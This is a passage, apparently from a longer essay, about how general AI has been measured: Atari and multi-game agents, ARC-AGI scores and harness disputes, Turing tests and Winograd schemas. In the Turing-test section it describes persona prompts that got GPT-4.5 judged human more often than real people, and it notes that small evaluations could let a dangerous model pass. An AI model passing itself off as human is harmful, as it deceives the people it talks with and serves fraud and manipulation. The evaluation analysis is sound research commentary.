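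Researchers then focused more on how much play a program needs. MEME, the agent in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022), cut the required experience 200-fold, which would reduce Agent57's 41 years to about eleven weeks. On *Alien*, it scored about 41,000 points after 200 million frames, while Agent57 had about 3,100 after a billion. A stricter test, Atari 100k, allows only 100,000 actions per game, or about two hours of play. With a limit like this, the same games come closer to measuring intelligence as Chollet defines it.

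Although the Atari test has been met and reinterpreted, researchers still use it to compare learning algorithms, usually under the stricter rules. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (2026) evaluates a new agent on the ten games where progress had been slowest, with sticky actions and a limit of 200 million frames. *Physical Atari* (2026) uses the games as a platform for robots that have to learn in real time.

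*AtariBench* (2026) tests general-purpose vision-language models, which take in pictures and text, on 20 Atari games. For 16 of the games, the team also found a publicly available network trained on that game alone, and these specialists came first in 14. Each trial lasted only 30 seconds, and the models tested included Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is no longer Google's newest. Even so, general models evidently do not yet match ordinary Atari specialists at fast games, although they can do a great deal that the specialists can't.

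### One network for many games

Training a single network on many games at once is harder than training one network per game, because learning one game can disturb what the network has learned about another. In *Multi-Game Decision Transformers*, Lee, Nachum and colleagues (2022) first tried a descendant of DQN on 41 Atari games together and got a median score of 68 per cent of human level. They did better with a method borrowed from language models.

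Their network learned from recordings of DQN agents at every stage of training, from beginner to expert. Each recording is a sequence of screens, actions and rewards, with the points still to come marked at each step. The network learned to predict each item in the sequence from the ones before it, except the screens. Simply imitating the recordings would reproduce the bad play too, so during a game the software has the network first pick a high but plausible number of future points, and then an action that fits that number.

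The agent scored 126 per cent of human level, compared with 101 per cent for the recordings. Networks trained on one game each did better. The figure is an average over the middle half of the games, a common way to stop a few enormous scores from dominating. This also leaves out the worst quarter, so a failure like MuZero's at *Venture* would not affect it.

In the same month, DeepMind published Gato, which Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022) describe in *A Generalist Agent*. They converted text, pictures, button presses and robot joint movements into the same kind of sequence and trained one network of 1.2 billion parameters to continue it. Depending on what comes before, Gato produces a sentence, a joystick move or a command for a robot arm. They trained it on 604 tasks, including Atari games, three-dimensional mazes and stacking real blocks.

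Reed and colleagues scored Gato on a scale where 0 is random play and 100 per cent is the score of the specialist program for that task. Gato scored above 50 per cent on over 450 of the 604 tasks. It also matched or beat the average human score in 23 Atari games. But the researchers chose the 50 per cent threshold themselves, and the figure of 450 tasks depends heavily on it. Of 45 tasks with a simulated robot arm, Gato scored above 50 per cent on 44, above 80 per cent on 35 and above 90 per cent on only three.

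Gato also depended on specialists that others had already trained for each task, because it learned most of its control skills by imitating them. By default, the tests began by showing it a successful demonstration. This is a useful way to build one system out of hundreds, but the results are weaker evidence that Gato could cope where no specialist exists.

Both networks needed more training to handle new tasks. Lee and colleagues held out five games, including *Pong* and *Space Invaders*, and adapted their network to each with 100,000 further training steps, a hundredth of the number in the original run. The survey *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023) explains that Gato could not learn a new task from examples alone because its input was too short to hold enough of them. *RoboCat* (2023), which applied Gato's training procedure to robot arms, used 100 to 1,000 human demonstrations for each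 new task.

A model may fail a dangerous task when it is released but succeed after a little extra training. Safety evaluators should therefore specify whether a threshold applies to the model as released or after this kind of adaptation.

### The dispute over scale

Reed and colleagues proposed that larger models, more computing power and increasingly varied training data could extend an agent like Gato to "any task, behavior and embodiment of interest". Nando de Freitas, a senior researcher on the project, went further on Twitter in May 2022, declaring that the game was over and everything now depended on scale. By scale he meant making such models bigger, safer and faster, with better memory and more kinds of data. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of this view, replied in an essay that neural networks still made elementary mistakes after years of scaling.

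Gato's results couldn't settle the dispute over whether enough scale would produce competence outside the training data. Almost all of its scores came from tasks in that data, so they showed that one network can hold hundreds of skills at once. Gato had needed retraining to handle tasks outside it. De Freitas's list was also so broad that much future progress would fit it. Better memory, for example, might come from a larger network or equally from a new design, which many of his critics wanted.

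### Games absent from training

A year before Gato, DeepMind had tried to prepare agents for unfamiliar games by training them on automatically generated ones. The software, XLand, creates a three-dimensional playground, fills it with objects and sets goals such as standing near a particular ball or keeping an opponent away from it. By DeepMind's count, its final agents trained on about 700,000 different games. They could play hide-and-seek and capture the flag without having trained on either, according to *How DeepMind's Generally Capable Agents Were Trained*, an explanation on the forum LessWrong.

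This approach repeats Pell's Metagame idea and has the same drawback. All the new games came from one generator, with the same physics and a limited set of possible goals. The agents also received each goal in a special code. A commenter on the LessWrong article warned that readers could easily overestimate the result if they imagined that the agents understood instructions in language.

DeepMind then turned to games that other companies had made for people. Its SIMA agent, announced in 2024, sees the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and follows instructions such as "chop down the tree". DeepMind trained several versions of SIMA, leaving out a different game each time. On average, they did nearly as well on the omitted game as an agent trained only on that game. Most of the tasks took only about ten seconds, so success at them falls far short of finishing a game.

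Commercial games were also harder to score than Atari games. A commercial game doesn't report whether the player has chopped down a tree, so DeepMind had to rely on human judges or software that reads the text on the screen, according to *GTAGym* (2026). *GTAGym* rebuilds missions from *Grand Theft Auto* and checks success in the game's internal state.

The next version, described in Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025), uses the company's Gemini model to reason about goals and talk with the player. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) says it generalises to virtual worlds it had not seen before. *Player-1* (2026) notes that SIMA 2 can also practise in worlds created by another DeepMind model, Genie 3, with Gemini judging its success. That removes the shortage of games, but the results then depend on Gemini's judgement instead of a score counter.

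Transfer to a new game can mean playing it without further training, or learning it better because of earlier training on other games. *NitroGen* (2026) presents a model trained on 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games, and reports a relative improvement of up to 52 per cent on unseen games over models trained from scratch. A rise from 25 to 38 per cent of tasks completed would be an improvement of that size. The conference version adds that the gain comes after further training on the new game. Pre-training therefore gives the model a useful head start, but the result does not show that it can play a new game without further training.

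### Finishing commercial games

In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra finished *Portal*, a 2007 puzzle game in which the player solves rooms by opening linked doorways in walls and floors. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze ran the experiment, and Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* describes the set-up. The model made 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571 at list prices.

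A general-purpose model thus completed a long three-dimensional game, which the language models of a few years earlier could not have done. The harness helped by pausing the game whenever the model was thinking, so speed didn't matter, and by supplying the player's position along with the screenshots. The model was probably also trained on some of the complete solutions to *Portal* that players have published since 2007. CozyBlaze said that the run should not count as a benchmark, but recalled OpenAI's 2016 goal of one agent for a wide variety of games.

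The agent Lumine has to react in real time, using only the picture on the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. *Lumine* (2025) describes a first version trained in the fantasy game *Genshin Impact*. This version finished the game's five-hour opening storyline and then, with no further training, played the five-hour first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*. It had not practised the second game, but the two are fairly similar, since the same company makes both.

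Its successor was trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games, according to *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026). Lumine 2 finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and of *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23, the first time an agent had completed modern big-budget games of this kind. The average player takes about 27.3 hours to finish *Cyberpunk 2077*, according to a tracking site cited in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026).

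This comparison favors the agent, as the old Atari baselines did, because human players are usually seeing the story for the first time and may stop to enjoy it. *Cyberpunk 2077* was evidently among Lumine 2's training games, since Zou says that its expansion, *Phantom Liberty*, was never seen in training but does not say this of the main game. Lumine 2 also finished the expansion's story, which is better evidence of generality than the faster time, although the expansion shares its controls, combat and much of its city with the main game. The agent also made hours of progress in *Phantom Blade Zero*, which was not in its training at all, but Zou does not report that it finished.

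Zou found that precise control of the character is no longer the main obstacle. The recurring failures come from memory and from in-context learning, the ability to learn something new during play without further training. Lumine 2 keeps a detailed record of the last 24 seconds and a sparser one of the last several minutes, but a player in a 20-hour story may need a clue from the previous evening.

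## Learning a new task without instructions: the ARC-AGI series

Lumine 2 practised on 134 games, so its skill at any one of them may owe more to experience than to a talent for learning. François Chollet based his definition of intelligence on that distinction. In his 2019 paper he defined a system's intelligence as its efficiency at acquiring skills over a range of tasks, given its priors, its experience and the difficulty of generalising. His full formula uses algorithmic information theory and gives the tasks different weights. In outline, for tasks on which the system reaches a set level of skill, it is

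intelligence = average over tasks of [ generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience) ]

Priors are whatever the system knows before it meets a task, including anything its programmers built in. Experience is the practice it gets. Generalisation difficulty is how much the final test differs from the practice. If one student masters a type of puzzle after three examples and another needs three thousand, both end up with the same skill, but the first is more intelligent by this definition.

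A developer who knows the tasks in advance can make a system good at them without making it any better at learning. Chollet therefore concluded that a test of intelligence needs tasks that are new to both the system and its developers and that require only knowledge every test taker has.

### Grid puzzles

Chollet published a test of this kind with the paper. The test is now called ARC-AGI-1, where ARC stands for Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus and AGI for artificial general intelligence. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids of coloured squares. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles rely on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that an object holds together.

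Here is a simple puzzle in this style. In the first pair, the input has a six-square red shape on the left and a two-square blue shape on the right, and only the red shape remains in the output. The rule might be to delete blue, to keep the shape on the left or to keep the larger shape. In the second pair, a five-square blue shape on the left remains and a three-square red one disappears, so the rule isn't to delete blue. In the third, the larger shape remains again, but it is on the right, so only the size rule fits all three pairs. The test grid has three shapes instead of two, and the solver must draw a grid with only the largest.

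People need about 30 seconds to solve a typical ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Every puzzle has its own rule, so memorising answers doesn't help a program, and three examples are far too few for ordinary statistical learning.

The first public contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. The winner solved about 20 per cent of the hidden puzzles by trying combinations of hand-written operations. In 2024 Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize, with a Grand Prize for an efficient open-source program that scored 85 per cent. That year the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 per cent (ARC Prize, 2024). The main advance was test-time training, in which a program trains its network a little further on the examples in each new puzzle before answering.

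Language models did badly until they learned to reason at length before answering. GPT-3 scored 0 per cent in 2020 and GPT-4o only 5 per cent in 2024. In December 2024 OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7 per cent within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5 per cent with 172 times as much computing. Chollet called this "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" (quoted in Willison 2024). OpenAI had trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, which are meant for training, and ARC Prize tested the model on 100 withheld puzzles. The harness hardly mattered, since a grid puzzle takes only one question and one answer.

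Strictly speaking, o3 did not meet the 85 per cent pass mark, because its better run exceeded the cost limit and the Grand Prize required an open-source model, which o3 was not. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize promised to continue the contest, with a harder set of puzzles, until an efficient open-source program reached the mark.

That set, ARC-AGI-2, appeared in March 2025 with the same format, but a solver may need to apply several rules in sequence or work out what a symbol in the grid stands for. People take about five minutes per puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winning entry in the 2025 contest scored 24.03 per cent. By December 2025 the start-up Poetiq had reached 75 per cent on the public puzzles by running GPT-5.2 in its own harness, according to The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI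 optimization* (2025).

Both versions are now saturated. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten models released since June 2026 each score 98.5 per cent on version 1. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 has the best score on version 2, 95.8 per cent, and several rivals are within two or three points.

ARC Prize has partly reinterpreted these results. It still credits version 1 with detecting the arrival of reasoning models when other benchmarks did not. But it believes that developers, deliberately or not, have since trained their models on huge numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent puzzles in the same format, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful reasoning. Repeated millions of times, this can cover most of the kinds of puzzle in the private set. ARC Prize's evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, in its reasoning, correctly took 3 to mean green and 6 to mean magenta, although it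 had received the grids as plain numbers with no mention of ARC.

That remark shows that the model knew the format well, but it doesn't show that the model had seen the private puzzles. The familiarity still weakens the result, because practice on similar puzzles counts as experience in Chollet's formula, and the same score indicates less intelligence if it took more experience to reach.

### Games with no stated goal

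ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released on 25 March 2026, consists of 135 small games instead of puzzles. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 squares in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a square. Nothing moves until the player acts, so reflexes don't matter. ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". The player must find out by experiment how each game works and what counts as winning, whereas general game players start with a complete set of rules and Atari agents at least receive a score after each move.

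In the game code-named cd82, for example, one key turns a bucket and another dips it in paint. The player has to notice a pattern in the top left corner, guess that the aim is to copy it, and work out which way the bucket must face before each dip. Each game has several levels. The first is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

The designers avoided letters, numbers, familiar objects and conventions such as green for "go". They considered two games probably too alike if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as the two separate solutions combined. Of the 135 games, 25 are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 to test commercial models and keeps the remaining 55 for its contest. It made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them different mechanics, so that practice on the public set would help less than it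 had with the grids.

### What 100 per cent means

To find out how well people play, ARC Prize recruited 486 members of the public and had them try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Participants received at least $115 for a 90-minute session and $5 for each game they finished. Ten people tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level on their first attempt.

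ARC Prize's statement that "humans can solve 100%" of the games means that each game was solved by some people, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester scored 48 per cent on the public games.

The score measures how many actions a player needs. For each level that an agent completes,

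level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)²

The human baseline is the median number of actions among the testers who completed that level, so it excludes those who got stuck. Only moves in the game count as actions, so thinking is not penalised. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error, which had done well in an early preview contest. The two best entries there mostly explored as much as they could, hoping to find a winning combination.

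ARC Prize then averages the levels of each game, giving level 2 twice the weight of level 1, level 3 three times the weight, and so on. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. The final result is the average over all games. Suppose that a game has five levels with a baseline of 20 actions each:

| What the agent does | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Finishes all five levels in 20 actions each | 100% |
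| Finishes the first three in 20 actions each, then gets stuck | 40% |
| Finishes all five in 40 actions each | 25% |
| Finishes all five in 100 actions each | 4% |

An agent that finishes the whole game at half the human pace gets a lower score than one that never gets past level 3. A low score can therefore come from a system that succeeds but learns slowly. ARC Prize also stops an agent that uses five times as many actions as the baseline, so an agent that would have succeeded after that point is counted as failing.

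An agent that beats the baseline on a level can earn extra credit. The text of the *ARC-AGI-3* report caps a level's score at 115 per cent, but the report's formula applies this cap to the ratio before squaring it, which would allow 132 per cent. Under either cap, an agent can score 100 per cent overall without beating the baseline on every level.

The explicit pass mark for ARC-AGI-3 was for an AI system to match human action efficiency, averaged over all the private games, the first time it encountered them.

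### The first scores and the minimal harness

At launch the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent. ARC Prize gave every model the same minimal harness, with no tools and a prompt of five short sentences. In the prompt, ARC Prize told the model that it was playing a game, that its goal was to win, and that its whole reply would carry over to the next turn.

ARC Prize chose this design mainly to compare companies directly through a shared interface and to measure the model's intelligence alone. A more elaborate harness also contains its builders' ideas. To test this concern, ARC Prize had hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games and then tried the harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a version of one game but stayed at 0 on another. The harness evidently supplied a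 strategy that suited only some games.

By May the scores were no better. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.43 per cent and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 records of play to find out why. The models often identified what a key did but could not turn this into a plan. In the game cd82, Opus discovered within six moves how to turn the bucket and how to dip it, but never combined the two actions to copy the pattern. Both models also mistook unfamiliar games for famous ones, such as *Tetris* or *Frogger*, and wasted moves on rules that didn't apply. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as *Breakout*.

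Models sometimes completed a level despite misunderstanding the game. In one game, the first level was forgiving enough that Opus completed it in 37 actions using the mistaken theory that a click teleported its character. The second level required the real rule, which involved pushing shapes into place, but Opus kept its theory and never recovered. Anyone who had seen only the first result would have assumed that Opus understood the game.

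Scores then began to rise, with GPT-5.6 Sol reaching 7.78 per cent on 9 July and Claude Opus 5 reaching 30.16 per cent on 24 July. GPT-5.6 Sol used the minimal harness. ARC Prize doesn't specify the harness for Opus 5 in its list of results, but it only adopted a second one in September, so Opus 5 presumably used the minimal one too.

### The harness dispute

On 29 July OpenAI argued that the minimal harness had held its model back. GPT-5.6 does much of its reasoning in private messages before it replies, and the harness deleted these after every action. The model could see its earlier moves and the brief notes in its replies, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again each turn. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part.

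OpenAI changed two settings. It kept the model's private reasoning from one turn to the next, and it used compaction, which replaces a long conversation with a summary. GPT-5.6's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, and the model produced a sixth as much text.

Outside researchers had gone much further. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against what had happened so far, and plan with it. They got about 99 per cent with two Claude models and 95 per cent with GPT-5.6. These are also scores on the public games, and when a game scored below 80 per cent, they tried again with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. ARC Prize wanted to exclude harnesses like this because they give the model a way to approach the problem.

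ARC Prize's objection to help designed for a particular task hardly applies to OpenAI's two settings. They contain no advice about games, and OpenAI uses them in its ordinary products and trains its models to work with them. The comparison with people also seems fairer with the settings on, because the human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next.

The minimal harness is still defensible. It lets a model carry forward anything it writes in its visible reply, so a model that loses track of the game has failed to take good notes, and taking notes is arguably part of the skill. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* says that a future AGI should be able to solve the games this way. Companies also manage memory differently, so if each model ran with its maker's own settings, a difference in score could come from either the model or the settings. Outsiders also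 cannot read the private reasoning that OpenAI's settings preserve.

In September ARC Prize decided to publish both kinds of result. It now calls the minimal version the Standard harness, and the one with a company's own memory features the Provider Adapter. It ran GPT-6 Astra on the 55 games for commercial models with each harness, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
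|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, reasoning effort made almost no difference, and the best adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000 for the best Standard run. With the Standard harness, Astra did twice as well with no reasoning as with a little, perhaps because a model without private reasoning reasons in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

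Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, pointed out that many news reports, including her own publication's, had compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with the adapter to GPT-5.6's 7.8 per cent with the Standard harness. That criticism is right, but her headline goes too far, because the model had improved a great deal on either measure. With settings much the same as the adapter's, GPT-5.6 had reached only 38.3 per cent in July, on easier games. With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 scored 7.8 per cent and Astra 62.7 per cent.

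The later results support this. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives the Standard scores of three more models, and the foundation's list has higher figures for the same models, which evidently come from the adapter:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
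| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| 2 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| 13 October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| 9 November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| 17 November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

With the Standard harness, the best score rose from 0.5 to 81.2 per cent in under eight months, so most of the progress since March does not depend on the adapter. But which model comes first does depend on the harness, as Claude Fable 5.2 leads with Standard and GPT-6.2 Astra leads with the adapter. The adapter scores are also too close together to show much about which model is better, while the Standard scores still differ widely.

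ARC Prize says that Astra "clears this bar", but no model has reached the pass mark under the conditions ARC Prize announced at launch. Whether the mark was met therefore depends on which rules apply.

### What ARC Prize predicted

Before any model did well, ARC Prize had said that saturating ARC-AGI-3 would not prove AGI, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can. It kept to this in September, while OpenAI presented Astra as the start of an AGI era. During the 2025 preview, the foundation had claimed only that while people still beat machines at such games "we do not have AGI", as The Decoder quoted it. Finding one such gap is enough to refute a claim of AGI, but closing it doesn't rule out others.

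The public message was less careful. In April, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* attributed the claim in its headline to the foundation. Chollet said more modestly at the time that any rapid rise in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, and his comment has held up better.

The foundation wrongly predicted that action efficiency would continue to separate people from machines. It had reasoned that even a successful AI would need to explore far more than a person. With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize now thinks that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as people.

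Astra's notes suggest how it managed this. It invented a shorthand for each game, in which "retract10 to2" meant shortening one of the coloured mechanisms to length 2. In a separate trial that let it run code, it wrote small programs to find routes through a maze, predict the guards' movements and check those predictions against the screen. It was building its own simulator, as the Google DeepMind system does from written rules, but using only what it observed. ARC Prize doesn't compare that trial with the human testers' results because the testers had no such tools.

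Astra was efficient only in the number of moves. Its best run cost roughly $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 for each game they attempted. The action count also leaves out what a model learned in training, although Chollet's formula divides by priors as well as experience. To deal with this, ARC Prize relies on its games being new. In May that seemed to work, since the models' knowledge of older games mostly misled them. Since then, developers could have trained models on large numbers of invented games in the same style, as ARC Prize believes happened with the grids. Outsiders can't easily check whether anyone did.

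### The 2026 contest and ARC-AGI-4

The annual contest has stricter rules than the tests of commercial models. Entries must run without internet access on limited hardware, and winners must publish their code. In the results of 4 December, four teams passed 85 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, the mark set in advance. Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 per cent and won the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize (EconoTimes, *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test*, 2026). The best score a year earlier was 24.03 per cent. Two years before these results, o3 had passed 85 per cent on the easier puzzles, at far greater cost.

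On ARC-AGI-3, Tufa Labs won with 72.56 per cent. The $700,000 prize for a perfect score remains unclaimed.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading entries, which scored 75.56 per cent on the contest's public ranking for ARC-AGI-3. The entry uses an open model, compressed to fit on a single graphics card. The agent tests each guess about a game's rules with a short series of moves, then saves the confirmed rules, the rejected guesses and any useful code in files it can consult later. The model does not change during the test games, so the agent learns them only through its notes. Frieder attributes the result to many separate improvements, none of them decisive.

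Each team built its harness for these particular tests, an advantage that the foundation's ranking of commercial models tries to discount. The contest scores therefore measure what a skilled team can get out of a small open model more than how general the model is. They also show how little hardware is now needed to play the games well. In March the best commercial models could barely play them, and by November an open model on one graphics card could score above 70 per cent, with enough engineering around it.

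ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, according to Faisal. The organization acknowledges that the games in version 3 are small, simple worlds with fixed rules and a definite way to win. The next version is meant to test invention, with tasks that need a new idea and not just the application of known ones. That will be harder to score than a game, which can detect a win automatically, because someone has to judge whether an idea is new and good.

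The foundation calls the gap between people and machines a moving target and expects to need new versions as AI improves. ARC Prize (2025) said it would work on shrinking the gap towards zero in future versions. The series has no overall pass mark, though each version has one. It would end only when nobody could find another task that people learn easily and machines do not.

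## Conversation tests, forecasts and contracts that define general AI

Nobody can ever be sure that ARC Prize has run out of tasks that separate people from machines. Others have tried to define general human-level AI by criteria they could check, such as a judge's verdict after a conversation, a list of existing tests or a sum of money.

### Turing's test and the Loebner Prize

Alan Turing proposed a test based on conversation in 1950. In his imitation game, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and both try to pass for the human. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably tell which is which. An interrogator can bring up almost any subject, so a program that knew only chess would soon fail. General game playing also relied on surprise tasks, but in Turing's game the interrogator makes them up on the spot.

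Turing left most of the rules of his test open. As Jones and Bergen point out in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), he suggested five-minute conversations but did not say whether the interrogators should be experts or what they should know about the witnesses. He also predicted that by about 2000 a machine would fool the average interrogator at least 30 per cent of the time.

Some organisers later treated that forecast as a pass mark. In 2014 the University of Reading announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test by convincing a third of the judges that it was human. The program posed as a 13-year-old boy from Ukraine, which gave the judges a reason to excuse its poor English and ignorance. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) counts it among the "clearly non-intelligent agents" that have won such events.

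The Loebner Prize, an annual contest that began in 1991, had a much harder pass mark. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, describes the 2018 final. Each of the four judges spent 25 minutes with each of the four programs while also talking to a person, so every program faced 100 minutes of expert questioning. A program had to fool half the judges to win the silver medal, and none ever did. The bronze medal went to the best program each year, no matter how unconvincing it was.

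Four judges are too few for a dependable result. If a program imitated people perfectly, each judge would be guessing, and the program would still have a 5 in 16 chance of fooling fewer than two of them and missing the medal.

Steve Worswick, whose chatbot Mitsuku won the bronze in 2018, noticed that the contest could also reward unhelpful answers. If a judge asks for the population of Norway, "no idea" is a more human answer than the exact figure, but it is neither intelligent nor useful. A program that can give the figure therefore has to withhold it to seem human. The organisers removed the judges in 2019 and then ended the contest, with the silver medal still unclaimed.

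### The first controlled pass

Jones and Bergen ran their study with 126 psychology students at the University of California, San Diego, and 158 people from Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Interrogators chatted with a person and an AI system side by side for five minutes and then said which one was human. Someone guessing at random would pick the AI system half of the time, so a system passed if interrogators judged it to be the human at a rate not significantly below 50 per cent.

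The language models received one of two prompts. The minimal prompt told the model to convince the interrogator that it was human, and supplied background such as recent news. The persona prompt also told it to behave like an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses some slang, doesn't know much about the world and mostly replies in fewer than five words. The comparison included ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple rules. The table gives the share of games in which interrogators took each system for the human:

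| System | Prolific participants | Students |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona prompt | 75.5% | 69.2% |
| Llama 3.1, persona prompt | 64.7% | 45.4% |
| Llama 3.1, minimal prompt | 47.1% | 26.4% |
| GPT-4.5, minimal prompt | 42.1% | 27.7% |
| ELIZA | 27.4% | 18.3% |
| GPT-4o, minimal prompt | 25.4% | 16.7% |

In both groups, GPT-4.5 with the persona prompt seemed more human than the real people. With the minimal prompt, neither GPT-4.5 nor Llama passed among the students, who may have had more in common with the human witnesses. Interrogators usually rejected ELIZA, which is good evidence that they weren't guessing. But ELIZA came within three points of the old 30 per cent mark among the Prolific participants, so that mark was far too low.

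GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test under the usual reading of its rules, but it is much less clear that the result is evidence of breadth. Interrogators could ask about anything, which was supposed to make the test general, but they rarely used that freedom. They made small talk in 61 per cent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent, and the median game had eight messages. When interrogators judged a witness to be human because it didn't know something, those verdicts were among their more accurate, as Worswick would have expected.

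The persona prompt could be seen as a trick, since it made the model say little and seem to know little. Jones and Bergen reply that a trick might save a machine from an obvious mistake but could not make it seem more human than the real person it was compared with. They also see little point in asking whether the model or the people who wrote the prompt deserve the credit, because a developer could train the persona into the model. Both replies reasonably defend the claim that GPT-4.5 can pass for a person. Jones and Bergen claim little more than that, and describe the test as one of humanlikeness.

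They have thus reinterpreted the test as a measure of whether a system can stand in for a person without anyone noticing, which matters for fraud and manipulation. For that purpose, it helps that the judges are ordinary people who can be wrong, because a fraudster's targets are too.

A later study shows how much a pass can depend on sample size. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports that a language model passed in Finnish, although the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three, which did not differ significantly from chance. The researchers had registered their criterion in advance. But with only 36 games, the margin of error is wide enough that the true rate could be two correct verdicts for every wrong one. When a pass requires only that researchers find no significant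 difference, a smaller study is easier to pass. A dangerous model could therefore pass an uplift trial that is too small to detect the danger.

### Winograd schemas

Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, wanted a test of understanding that did not depend on deceiving anyone. In 2010 he proposed the Winograd Schema Challenge, which consists of pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large.
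- The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small.

"It" means the trophy in the first sentence and the suitcase in the second. Only one word differs, so a crude rule such as "choose the nearest noun" gets one sentence right and the other wrong. The test uses one sentence from each pair, picked at random, so a program that knows nothing about objects and containers should score 50 per cent. People score about 95 per cent, and Levesque and his colleagues believed that a program would need common sense to match them.

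Good pairs were hard to write. Ernest Davis, who wrote most of them, produced about three an hour, and the standard collection stopped at 285 sentences. At the only contest, held in 2016, the organisers tested six programs on 60 ambiguous pronouns from existing texts, which were easier to find. The best program scored 58 per cent.

Language models overtook these programs within three years. In May 2019 a team led by Vid Kocijan reached 72.5 per cent on 273 of the standard sentences, and in November another team reached 90.1 per cent.

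In February 2011 Douglas Hofstadter, who had been wrong about chess, warned Davis by email that this test would only inspire "ultra-clever brute-force techniques" and bring nobody closer to understanding language. Kocijan, Davis and their co-authors later acknowledged that he was right. They concluded that the test was easy for people and easy to score but did not adequately test common sense.

The designers' main explanation is that they had confused a task with a method. People use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to, so the designers assumed that a machine would have to as well. A model trained on huge amounts of text could apparently learn enough about how words go together to manage without common sense. Some of the test sentences also contained clues. In one, a tree crashes through a roof and the owner has to get "it" repaired or removed, depending on the version. A program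 need only know that people repair roofs more often than they repair trees. Other researchers found that simple associations like this would solve 37 of the 273 sentences.

The designers had considered asking programs to explain their answers, which might have exposed shallow methods, but nobody knew how to score the explanations. They chose a version that was easier to mark but gave weaker evidence. In this account, they also doubted that language models had reliable common sense. That judgement concerns models that are now several years old, but the criticism of the test doesn't depend on it, because models with and without common sense could both have scored 90 per cent.

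### A definition for forecasters

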